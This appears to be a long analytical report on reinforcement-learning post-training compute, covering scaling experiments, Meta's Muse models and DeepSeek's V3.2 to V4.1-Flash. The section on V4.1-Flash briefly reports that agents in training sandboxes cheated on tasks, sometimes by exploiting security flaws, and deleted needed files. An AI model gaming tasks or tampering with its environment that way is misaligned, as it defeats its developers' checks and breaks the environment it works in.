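That comparison probably overstates the effect of the precision fix. The early recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so its ceiling is extrapolated from a short run. Khatri and colleagues later combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then tested it with one choice removed at a time. Removing the precision fix hardly changed the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model. Nearly all the variants ended within 2 points of one another, about the same spread as repeated runs of a single recipe. They differed mainly in speed. The fix still helped on a larger model, however. The ceiling therefore depends on the whole combination, and a developer who lacks one improvement may get most of its benefit from others.

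Some choices raise the ceiling but slow progress early in the run. Khatri and colleagues used a batch of 768 answers per step in most of their experiments and 2,048 in the longest run. The table compares the two batch sizes using their fitted curves, again assuming a starting score of 30 percent.

| GPU-hours | Score with batch of 768 (%) | Score with batch of 2,048 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 57.9 | 42.8 |
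| 40,000 | 60.8 | 61.1 |
| 100,000 | 61.0 | 63.7 |

A developer with only 8,000 GPU-hours is better off with the smaller batch, but its model will then level off near 61 percent even if the developer later buys more compute. Letting the model write longer answers involves a similar tradeoff. Raising the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the ceiling from 61 to 64.5 percent, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to make half of its gain. The benefit of a good recipe therefore depends partly on the compute budget, because some of the best settings help only in long runs.

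Khatri and colleagues also tested their own versions of published recipes, including DeepSeek's GRPO and MiniMax's. Each had a lower ceiling than ScaleRL or took longer to approach its ceiling. The GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers hit the length limit. DeepSeek's own training may have a higher ceiling than this run, because a company tunes its method for its own models and DeepSeek has since added stabilising methods.

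Even with a fixed recipe and a fixed total of RL compute, developers can divide the compute in different ways. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models with equal amounts of compute. When a simple rule graded the answers, the best runs they observed used about 72 percent of the compute to update the model. When a second model graded the reasoning, the best share was about 44 percent, partly because the grader used some of the compute. They tested few settings, but the result is a reason to be careful with compute ratios, because two developers with the same RL compute may divide it differently between updating the model and other work.

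### How long a better recipe stays an advantage

MiniMax published its precision fix in June 2025. By October, Khatri and colleagues had tested it and published a training recipe that included it. Their recipe only combines methods that others had already described. Any developer who read the paper could start using the recipe at once, so any advantage from it would last about as long as it takes to adapt the software and train the next model. Epoch AI's estimate of three months for reproducing a leader's method seems about right here.

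The follower also saves the cost of the search. At an illustrative price of $5 per GPU-hour, the 400,000 GPU-hours would have cost $2 million. The follower can use the curve-fitting method to compare recipes with short runs before committing to a long one, but this helps leaders at least as much, since they have more money at stake in each long run.

Copying a recipe still takes some work. Khatri and colleagues tried GSPO, another published training method, on their 8-billion-parameter model, and it did poorly at its original settings. It did well after they retuned it, but some runs still collapsed, and on the larger model restarting from an earlier point did not fix the training. A follower with few engineers or a different type of model may need months to make a published method reliable.

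Leading companies publish few of their recipes, and the advantage from an unpublished improvement can last longer, though outsiders can't measure how much longer. Khatri and colleagues removed one choice at a time from a training recipe, and their results suggest that several combinations lead to nearly the same ceiling. Rivals may therefore be able to match the effect of an unpublished improvement without discovering it.

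### What more pretraining adds

A better base model is harder to copy, because building one requires a long and expensive pretraining run. In July 2026, Shen and colleagues measured how much the base model matters. They used chess because it let them control everything the model learned. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. For four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, they stopped pretraining at different points, which gave them 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, each model learned to write a chain of thought that laid out possible continuations of the game in chess moves instead of words.

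Their results fit a simple formula:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(parameters, tokens) × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ reference compute)

Pretraining loss is the model's error at predicting the next move in human games. The first term is the score at a fixed reference amount of RL compute, and it rises as the loss falls. The second term, g, is how many points the model gains from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grows mainly with the number of pretraining tokens and, to a smaller extent, with model size.

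The loss predicted the final score very well. The rank correlation between them, in absolute value because a lower loss means a higher score, was 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute and 0.99 at the largest. Surprisingly, the loss predicted scores before reinforcement learning less accurately. Two base models with similar test scores can therefore still differ in how well they will do after long training.

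A developer that has pretrained its model on more data can therefore extend its lead over another developer even when both add the same amount of RL compute. This doesn't require the growing compute ratio that Amodei's argument needed. The effect ends when the better model nears the maximum score on the test, as Shen and colleagues saw on easy puzzles, where their strongest models had little room to improve.

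The best share of total compute to spend on reinforcement learning also rose with the budget. For the model with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5 to 32 percent. With a small budget, more pretraining helped more than starting reinforcement learning earlier, because a weak base model learned little from its attempts. When Shen and colleagues also used their formula to choose the best model size, the share rose from about 20 percent at 50 million parameters to 28 percent at 680 million.

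If this holds for larger models, the richest developers should have an even bigger lead in RL compute than in total compute. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's total compute and spends 28 percent of its FLOP on reinforcement learning, while the follower spends 20 percent. The leader then has 14 times the follower's RL compute but only nine times its pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so 28 percent of the FLOP could take about half of the GPU-hours (at 25 percent utilisation for pretraining and 10 percent for reinforcement learning). A developer who pays for GPU time would therefore probably spend a smaller share of its FLOP on reinforcement learning.

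Shen and colleagues tested whether their main results also held in mathematics. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, saved 14 versions along the way and gave each the same post-training. The versions with more pretraining again scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster during it.

Khatri and colleagues also applied ScaleRL to a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters and 16 experts. Its ceiling was 71 percent, compared with 61 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model, and it exceeded the smaller model's result with a sixth of the RL compute. The two models also differ in architecture, so size may not be the only cause. DeepSeek's comparison of R1-Zero with Qwen2.5-32B also suggests that larger models reach better results with RL.

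However, the benefit of model size seems to level off. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. Each time a model's RL compute doubled, its error rate fell by a constant proportion. This proportion was larger for larger models, but it grew much less beyond 32 billion parameters. Early on, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one because it could complete more training steps with the same compute.

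Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3 models and found curves of the same shape but lower scores. The largest Llama model reached about 50 percent and the largest Qwen model about 59 percent, although they were almost the same size and went through the same reinforcement learning. The difference must have come from what the two companies had done before that stage. A follower therefore cannot match a better base model just by using as many parameters.

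### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

How far a base model limits its developer depends on a disputed question. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems that it already solved now and then. To tell these apart, researchers compare the pass rate, or pass@1, with pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem:

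pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@64. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them in 10 percent of attempts. Its pass@1 is 10 percent, and its pass@64 is 99.9 percent. After reinforcement learning, it solves one problem in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 is now 45 percent, and its pass@64 is 50 percent.

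Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in 2025. Base models matched or beat their RL-trained versions when both had many attempts, which suggested that the training had only made existing abilities more reliable. But in the same year, Liu and colleagues found that after about 2,000 steps of training, a small model solved problems that its base model had missed.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both effects in the same experiments. They trained Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a set of coding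 problems.

They also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers to each. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 instead of 3.24. But 12.7 percent of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to that question. This is weak evidence of new abilities, because a strategy that the base model uses in 5 percent of its attempts would be missing from 16 answers 44 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model, that pass@k can rise even if training only changes how often the model picks strategies it already has, so a higher pass@k does not settle the dispute.

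In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues could inspect the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from an initial probability below 5 percent into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. Pass@16 stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest model, and more pretraining often raised it more than the same compute used for reinforcement learning.

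If reinforcement learning (RL) mainly improves reliability, a follower with a weak base model cannot catch up by spending more on RL. But a follower with a good base model and little RL compute can make up much of its disadvantage by letting the model try many times, provided a program can pick out the right answer. A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts needs 114 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success, while one that solves it half the time needs four. The more reliable model is better for the large share of real work where no program can check the answers, because a user of the other model would have to read all 114.

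If reinforcement learning adds abilities, the leader can use its extra RL compute to reach solutions that the follower would never find by repeated attempts. But a follower with a weaker base model and plenty of RL compute could then also overtake a rival that relied on pretraining.

The experiments so far fit the first possibility better, although training can turn very rare successes into common ones. But most of the runs were short. Cheng and colleagues measured these changes after 200 steps, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. Much longer training might add abilities that short runs do not.

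### From small models to the frontier

All these experiments are small by the standards of leading developers. If half of the GPU time that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4 went into reinforcement learning, that stage took about 1,200 times as many GPU-hours as ScaleRL's longest run, though Grok 4 was trained on slower chips. The largest chess model trained with reinforcement learning had 680 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

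The tasks were also narrow. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics hardly improved coding or science scores and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. A developer therefore needs suitable tasks in every field where it wants to compete, and a lead in mathematics may not put it ahead elsewhere. Developers who are short of tasks may be able to reuse them. With the total amount of training fixed, Tan and colleagues could repeat each problem up to 25 times without getting worse results, although 100 repetitions harmed the model. But companies that train for far longer would run out sooner of problems that their model still fails some of the time.

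Predictions were also less reliable outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of their runs, then continued the runs to step 350. The forecasts were good for mathematics but often poor for coding and planning. Over the first 200 steps, an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted almost equally well, although only the curve has a ceiling. So a company's scores may be close to their ceiling even if they have risen steadily with each increase in RL compute.

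The ceilings probably do not carry over to the frontier, because each one applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and leading developers keep replacing both. The finding that recipes and base models affect what a developer gets from its RL compute seems more likely to hold there, since it appeared in chess and mathematics, in several families of models, and at sizes from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. The size of the effect in the newest models is unknown.

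### Meta's Muse Spark

Meta had money, chips and experience with stable reinforcement learning, but still trailed the leaders in 2026. It planned to invest $115 billion to $135 billion that year, according to a summary on daily.dev. In 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). Several Meta researchers helped develop ScaleRL, though the company has not said whether it used that recipe for its own products.

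On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first new model in a year. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning. On the training tasks, pass@1 and pass@16 both rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and accuracy also improved on tasks outside the training set. Meta concluded that the model had become more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. That is plausible, but 16 attempts may be too few to show a loss of variety, since Cheng and colleagues found one at 1,024 attempts.

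Meta did not disclose how much compute the reinforcement learning took. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed too.

Muse Spark did well in independent tests but did not lead. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), it scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Meta's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 18, but it was not a reasoning model. Muse Spark was weaker at practical work than at answering questions. It was rated 1,427 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, while GPT-5.4 was rated 1,676. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, it scored 42.5 percent, while its rivals scored about 76 percent.

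Part of the gap may come from inference compute. Meta penalised long reasoning when training Muse Spark, which used 58 million tokens to complete the index. GPT-5.4 used 120 million and Claude Opus 4.6 used 157 million. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Muse Spark with only 57 million.

The choice of tasks probably mattered more. Meta named coding and long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, as weaknesses that needed more investment. Smooth gains on tasks in the training set do not help much with tasks outside it.

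The base model may also have held Muse Spark back. Meta had rebuilt its pretraining and said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. But it called Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", and was already developing larger models. Fortune (2026) explains that Meta uses each generation on the ladder to test its approach before moving to the next.

Meta narrowed the gap over the next few months. By July Artificial Analysis had changed its index, and the April model scored 43 on the new index. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports a score of 51 for the new version and 60 for the leader, Claude Fable 5. In August, its *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reported 54 for the next version and 61 for the new leader, Claude Opus 5. Performance on agentic tasks had improved considerably, but the cost per task had risen, so some of the gain may have come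 from more inference compute.

In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it had trained at a data centre with about a gigawatt of power. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares the strongest version with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks that Meta had targeted in post-training and tasks it had not. At a given score on the targeted tasks, the new model did better on the others than the older model's trend would predict. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model, which it says helps the gains from post-training carry over to unfamiliar tasks. The result agrees with the chess and mathematics experiments and comes from a model near the frontier. But Meta had also changed its reinforcement learning and trained the new model on a wide range of long tasks, which could have produced some of the improvement.

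## DeepSeek-V3.2 and the cost of keeping up

In December 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2, an open-weight model that it presented as a match for OpenAI's GPT-5. At the start of its technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek wrote that closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, had been improving faster than open ones in recent months, and that the gap appeared to be widening. It blamed three weaknesses of open models: they handled long texts inefficiently, their developers used too little computation for post-training, and they did poorly as agents, which use tools over many steps.

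### Was the gap widening?

DeepSeek offered V3.2 as the remedy for all three weaknesses, so it stood to benefit from this diagnosis. It did not measure the trend, and the scores it collected are mixed. In January 2025, R1 matched o1 on the AIME and trailed it by 4 points on GPQA Diamond. By December, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking was within a point of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the 2025 AIME, where both scored about 95 percent, but trailed it by 7 points on GPQA Diamond and 14 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Tool-Decathlon, a test of long tasks with many tools, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 17.6 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 38.6. The gap was small where scores were close to the maximum and large on harder tests, many of which did not exist when R1 came out.

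In *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the diagnosis. He thought open models had fallen steadily further behind since R1, and that DeepSeek had probably been about eight months behind even then. This is an outside opinion, but he did not measure the gap either.

The claim about post-training is easier to check. R1's post-training took about 5.5 percent as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining. Six months later, xAI's chart for Grok 4 showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At least one closed developer was therefore using much more compute than DeepSeek and devoting a much larger share of it to post-training.

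### More than 10 percent of pretraining

For V3.2, DeepSeek raised its post-training budget to more than 10 percent of the cost of pretraining. It did not say how much more, or which training it counted as pretraining. If it meant V3's 2.664 million GPU-hours, post-training took at least about 266,000 GPU-hours, or $533,000 at $2 per hour. That minimum is 1.8 times the total for R1. If half of Grok 4's estimated training cost went into reinforcement learning, xAI spent about 460 times the V3.2 minimum.

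A chip shortage could hardly have prevented a run of this size. The 2,048 GPUs DeepSeek used to pretrain V3 could have finished it in under six days, and the 50,000 chips the company reportedly had could have finished it in under six hours. A shortage may still have limited DeepSeek indirectly, because experiments usually take several times as much compute as the final run and the company also needs GPUs to serve its users.

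DeepSeek reported that scores had risen steadily over several months as it extended its RL budget, and it expected further gains from spending more.

### Cheaper attention over long texts

When a language model processes a token, its attention mechanism normally compares that token with every earlier one. The work for a whole text therefore grows with the square of its length, so long rollouts take a lot of compute. V3.2 uses a small, low-precision indexer to give each earlier token a rough relevance score. The main attention mechanism then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is about one token in sixty at the end of a 128,000-token text. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but this takes far less arithmetic than full attention.

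DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model, V3.1. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the full attention mechanism. Then it trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, about 6 percent of the number used to pretrain V3. In September 2025 it released a trial version with the same post-training as V3.1, and voters in Chatbot Arena rated the two almost equally.

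The change lets DeepSeek generate more long rollouts with the same chips, a saving that a compute ratio in GPU-hours misses.

### Specialists that teach the final model

To make V3.2, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models from the same base model, each with its own large-scale reinforcement learning. The specialists covered mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. DeepSeek then distilled them into V3.2 by training the final model on answers they generated in their fields.

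After this step, the final model was slightly worse than each specialist in the specialist's field. Thousands of steps of reinforcement learning then closed the gap. In this last stage, DeepSeek trained the model on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together, because a model that trains on them one after another tends to forget what it learned earlier.

### Keeping GRPO stable

V3.2's reinforcement learning still used GRPO. DeepSeek now computed an answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. It also made four changes to keep long training runs stable.

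The first concerns the penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. When the current model gave a token a much lower probability than the reference copy did, the old formula put no limit on how strongly that token could pull the model back toward the reference copy. A few rare tokens could therefore outweigh everything else in an update. DeepSeek corrected the formula by weighting each token by its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. In mathematics, DeepSeek sometimes got better results with a very weak penalty or none.

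DeepSeek generates a large batch of answers and uses it for several updates, so the later updates train the model on answers from an older version of itself. Models learn a lot from their own mistakes, but a mistake that the current model would almost never make can mislead it. DeepSeek therefore ignores below-average answers that the current model is too unlikely to produce, but keeps good answers however old they are.

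The third change applies to mixture-of-experts models. Rounding differences between the generating program and the training program can send the same token to different experts, so training adjusts parameters that weren't used to generate the answer. DeepSeek records which experts handled each token during generation and uses the same ones in training. It called this crucial for stability and had done it since an update of V3 in March 2025.

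Finally, the generating program excludes very improbable tokens so that the model does not learn from nonsense. If the training program considers all tokens, the two programs' probabilities again differ. DeepSeek now saves the list of excluded tokens and applies it in training. With this change, the model was less likely to mix languages, which had been a fault of R1-Zero.

DeepSeek did not publish runs that leave out one of these changes at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. But it described all four in enough detail for other developers to copy them.

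### Why compute needs tasks

GRPO learns nothing from tasks that the model always solves or always fails, so a larger RL budget also calls for more suitable tasks. For V3.2, DeepSeek assembled about 85,000 agent tasks:

| Type of task | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Questions written by AI agents, with real web search |
| Coding | 24,667 | Real software problems and their fixes from GitHub |
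| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Existing problems in mathematics, logic and data science |
| General agent tasks | 4,417 | 1,827 artificial environments |

An AI agent built the artificial environments. To create a travel-planning task, for instance, it collected data on hotels and restaurants, wrote tools for looking them up, and proposed a simple task with a solution and a program to check the solution. Then it made the task harder step by step. DeepSeek kept only tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts. For coding tasks, another agent installed the software, and DeepSeek checked that the known fix made failing tests pass without breaking others.

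In a sample of 50 artificial general tasks, the trial version of V3.2 solved 12 percent on the first attempt and GPT-5 solved 62 percent, so the tasks were hard but possible. DeepSeek then trained a model only on tasks of this kind. The model improved considerably on three outside tests of tool use, while reinforcement learning on only search and coding did not improve results on those tests.

American developers buy many of their tasks. Kan and colleagues reported a price of more than $5,000 for a decent coding task. At that price, DeepSeek's 24,667 coding tasks would have cost over $123 million, more than 200 times the minimum computing cost of V3.2's post-training. DeepSeek's automatically built tasks are probably worth less than those written by expensive engineers, but a follower can still save a lot of money by building tasks automatically.

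By a rough calculation, the 85,000 tasks could support about three times the minimum training budget for V3.2. This assumes that DeepSeek used each task 25 times, the most that Tan and colleagues could manage without worse results, and generated 16 answers of 30,000 tokens each time. That would be 34 million rollouts and about a trillion tokens, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take about 850,000 GPU-hours at 10 percent utilisation. So DeepSeek had enough tasks for this run, but a run ten times as large would have needed several times as many.

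The stage of training determines whether tasks or chips limit a follower more. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). His explanation fits pretraining best, since DeepSeek attributed V3.2's narrower knowledge to having used less training compute than the leaders. In reinforcement learning, V3.2's small budget and its results on unfamiliar tools suggest that suitable tasks were at least as scarce as chips. The two shortages are connected, though, because AI agents that build and check tasks also need chips. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz considers the curation of environments "overwhelmingly a function of compute".

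### V3.2 against GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro

DeepSeek also released V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version that it trained only on reasoning, with a smaller penalty for long answers. The table gives DeepSeek's scores, with the average number of output tokens per answer (in thousands) shown in brackets.

| Test | GPT-5 (high) | Gemini 3 Pro | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (%) | 94.6 (13) | 95.0 (15) | 93.1 (16) | 96.0 (23) |
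| LiveCodeBench (%) | 84.5 (13) | 90.7 (13) | 83.3 (16) | 88.7 (27) |
| Codeforces (rating) | 2,537 (29) | 2,708 (22) | 2,386 (42) | 2,701 (77) |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 85.7 (8) | 91.9 (8) | 82.4 (7) | 85.7 (16) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (%) | 26.3 (15) | 37.7 (15) | 25.1 (21) | 30.6 (35) |

V3.2 came close to GPT-5, which was about four months old, but was clearly behind Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released weeks earlier. In tests of agentic tool use, V3.2 beat GPT-5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 46 percent to 35 but lost on MCP-Mark by 38 to 51.

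Speciale caught up with Gemini in programming contests by generating three and a half times as many tokens. By Ord's exchange rate, that increase in tokens has about the same effect as a tenfold increase in RL compute. On Humanity's Last Exam, Speciale used more than twice as many tokens as Gemini and still scored 7 points lower. Longer answers made up for less training when reasoning was enough, but not when the model lacked the necessary knowledge.

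Speciale also reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. DeepSeek used a lot of inference compute for these results. For each informatics problem, it generated 500 solutions, filtered them and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. In mathematics, the model repeatedly checked and revised its proofs.

Mowshowitz concluded that V3.2 was cheap, slow and strongest in mathematics, and that in practice it did worse than its benchmarks suggested. When he asked readers for their experiences, almost nobody replied. Some independent tests he quotes were more favourable. In one mathematics test, Speciale tied with Gemini 3 Pro for first place and cost $1.07 to run, while GPT-5 cost $20.64. In another test, though, Speciale's average answer had 47,000 tokens. At the reported 30 to 40 tokens per second, an answer of that length takes 20 to 26 minutes,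 so users who need quick answers would not consider the models equal even if their scores were.

### V4: a larger base model and more teachers

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and the final version of the larger model, V4-Pro, on 13 August, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. That works out to about 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining compute, three times as much as for V3. The smaller model, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters.

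*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a new way of combining the specialists, called on-policy distillation. DeepSeek still trained each specialist with GRPO. In V3.2, the final model had learned to imitate answers that the specialists wrote. In V4, the final model generated its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each token closer to those of the specialist in that field. This corrects the mistakes that the final model itself makes and gives it feedback on every token instead of one score per answer. DeepSeek used more than ten specialists for V4, and on-policy distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning at the end of V3.2's training.

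DeepSeek also changed how it grades work that no program can check. The model being trained grades answers against a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its other skills. This method requires far fewer human judgements than training a separate reward model.

DeepSeek's account of V4's post-training does not give the compute used, so there is no figure to compare with V3.2's 10 percent. V4's architecture further reduced the computation and memory needed for long rollouts. At a length of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per token as V3.2 and a tenth as much memory for its key-value cache.

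DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. Its own figures for Humanity's Last Exam fit that estimate well, with V4-Pro scoring 37.7 percent, matching Gemini 3 Pro's score from five months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, V4-Pro scored 90.1 percent, still below Gemini 3 Pro's 91.9. On 30 coding tasks from DeepSeek's own engineers, V4-Pro solved 67 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70. Opus 4.5 was also about five months old, so the lag in coding was probably near the upper end of DeepSeek's range or beyond it. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* also judged that the model felt further behind than DeepSeek said and had not closed the gap with American closed models.

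*DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes a later update of V4-Flash as a new fine-tune of the existing model, so the update gives a rare view of post-training on its own. On Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, V4-Flash scored 33 percent in April, and DeepSeek listed 58.6 percent for it in September. With tools, its score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 45.1 to 51.5 percent. If DeepSeek tested both versions in the same way, better post-training alone produced large gains within five months. It is unclear how much of this came from additional compute.

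### V4.1-Flash: the same recipe with more tasks

On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters in its main network, about a third as many as V4-Pro. The model uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2026) credited new pretraining methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Four days later, DeepSeek retired V4-Pro and moved its users to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro is ready.

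*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) says that the post-training algorithms were essentially unchanged. DeepSeek put nearly all its effort into tasks and environments, and credits them with essentially all the post-training gains. It trained the model to construct tasks, rewarding it for making them difficult and free of errors. Some tasks recreate the tools that employees and partners use at work, including situations where earlier models had failed. For coding tasks, one agent designs the task, another builds the environment and several others attempt it. Another agent then looks for errors and ways to cheat, and sends faulty tasks for repair.

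Such training also needs many ordinary computers. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run programs, and DeepSeek had to run millions of sandboxes at once, up from hundreds of thousands for V4. Agents often tried to cheat, sometimes by exploiting recently published security flaws, and some deleted files their environment needed. DeepSeek had to tighten the sandboxes to prevent this. A model learns the wrong thing from a task it can pass by cheating, so a follower needs reliable checks as well as many tasks.

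DeepSeek's charts show scores on coding tasks rising with the number of RL steps, but they don't show how much total compute those steps used. DeepSeek raised scores further by merging the parameters of models from different training runs into one model and continuing RL from there.

The scores below are DeepSeek's, for each model at its highest setting:

| Test (%) | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
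|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 87.9 | 90.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 43.3 | 34.4 | 11.8 | 30.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 51.8 | 39.9 | 12.4 | 31.2 |
| DeepSWE | 74.0 | 73.0 | 62.7 | 74.2 |
| ProgramBench | 37.0 | 23.0 | 15.5 | 20.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 28.6 | 26.7 | 25.7 | 31.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.4 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 90.9 |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, all four models score within 3 points of each other. Their scores are much further apart on the two harder versions, where V4.1-Flash trails Opus 5 by 13 and 21 points. TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* also cited Humanity's Last Exam, where V4.1-Flash scored 36.8 percent and Opus 5 scored 56.3 percent.

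Before post-training, the base models of V4.1-Flash and V4-Pro had similar scores in reasoning and coding. Afterwards, V4.1-Flash scored about two and a half times as high as V4-Pro on the harder versions of Terminal-Bench. The most likely causes are better tasks and more reinforcement learning, although V4.1-Flash also had a new architecture and newer pretraining data. Post-training did much less for knowledge. V4.1-Flash's base model answered 42 percent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, compared with 55 percent for V4-Pro's, and after post-training V4.1-Flash was still behind V4-Pro on GPQA Diamond.

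This time DeepSeek did not estimate its lag in months. It claimed that V4.1-Flash could complete over 95 percent of real-world tasks, but did not explain how it got that figure. It also acknowledged that, despite similar benchmark scores, the model did not match the best closed systems on the hardest problems. DeepSeek planned to improve further by scaling up data, model size and reinforcement learning together, which will require more chips and more tasks.

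## Starting from another developer's model or outputs

DeepSeek paid to pretrain its own base models and to train its own specialists with reinforcement learning. A developer can avoid part of that expense by distilling a stronger model, which means training on its answers, or by starting its own reinforcement learning from someone else's open-weight model.

### The models trained on R1's answers

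Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, none of the six received reinforcement learning. The last row of the table shows the results when DeepSeek instead trained Qwen2.5-32B with large-scale reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces (rating) |
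|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2,029 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1,633 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1,691 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1,481 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1,205 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1,189 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 32B with RL only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 | not given |

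On the AIME, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored about 7 points lower than R1 but nearly 26 points higher than its RL-trained counterpart. It was also much cheaper to make. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. One pass over that many tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 860 GPU-hours on H800s at 25 percent utilisation. At $2 per hour, that is about $1,700. If answers in the reinforcement-learning run averaged 4,000 tokens, that run took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 10 percent utilisation, it would have used about 15,000 GPU-hours and cost $29,000. Several passes over the distillation examples would reduce the difference in cost, but distillation would still be cheaper.

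The low price is only possible because someone has already paid for the teacher. R1's post-training took 147,000 GPU-hours, on top of V3's pretraining.

Smaller models copied R1 less well. AIME scores fell by 3 points between the 32-billion-parameter model and the 14-billion one, by another 14 points at 7 billion, and by another 27 at 1.5 billion. The smallest model still beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AIME, but it scored below both on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. So a high mathematics score is weak evidence of how much of the teacher's general ability a student has picked up.

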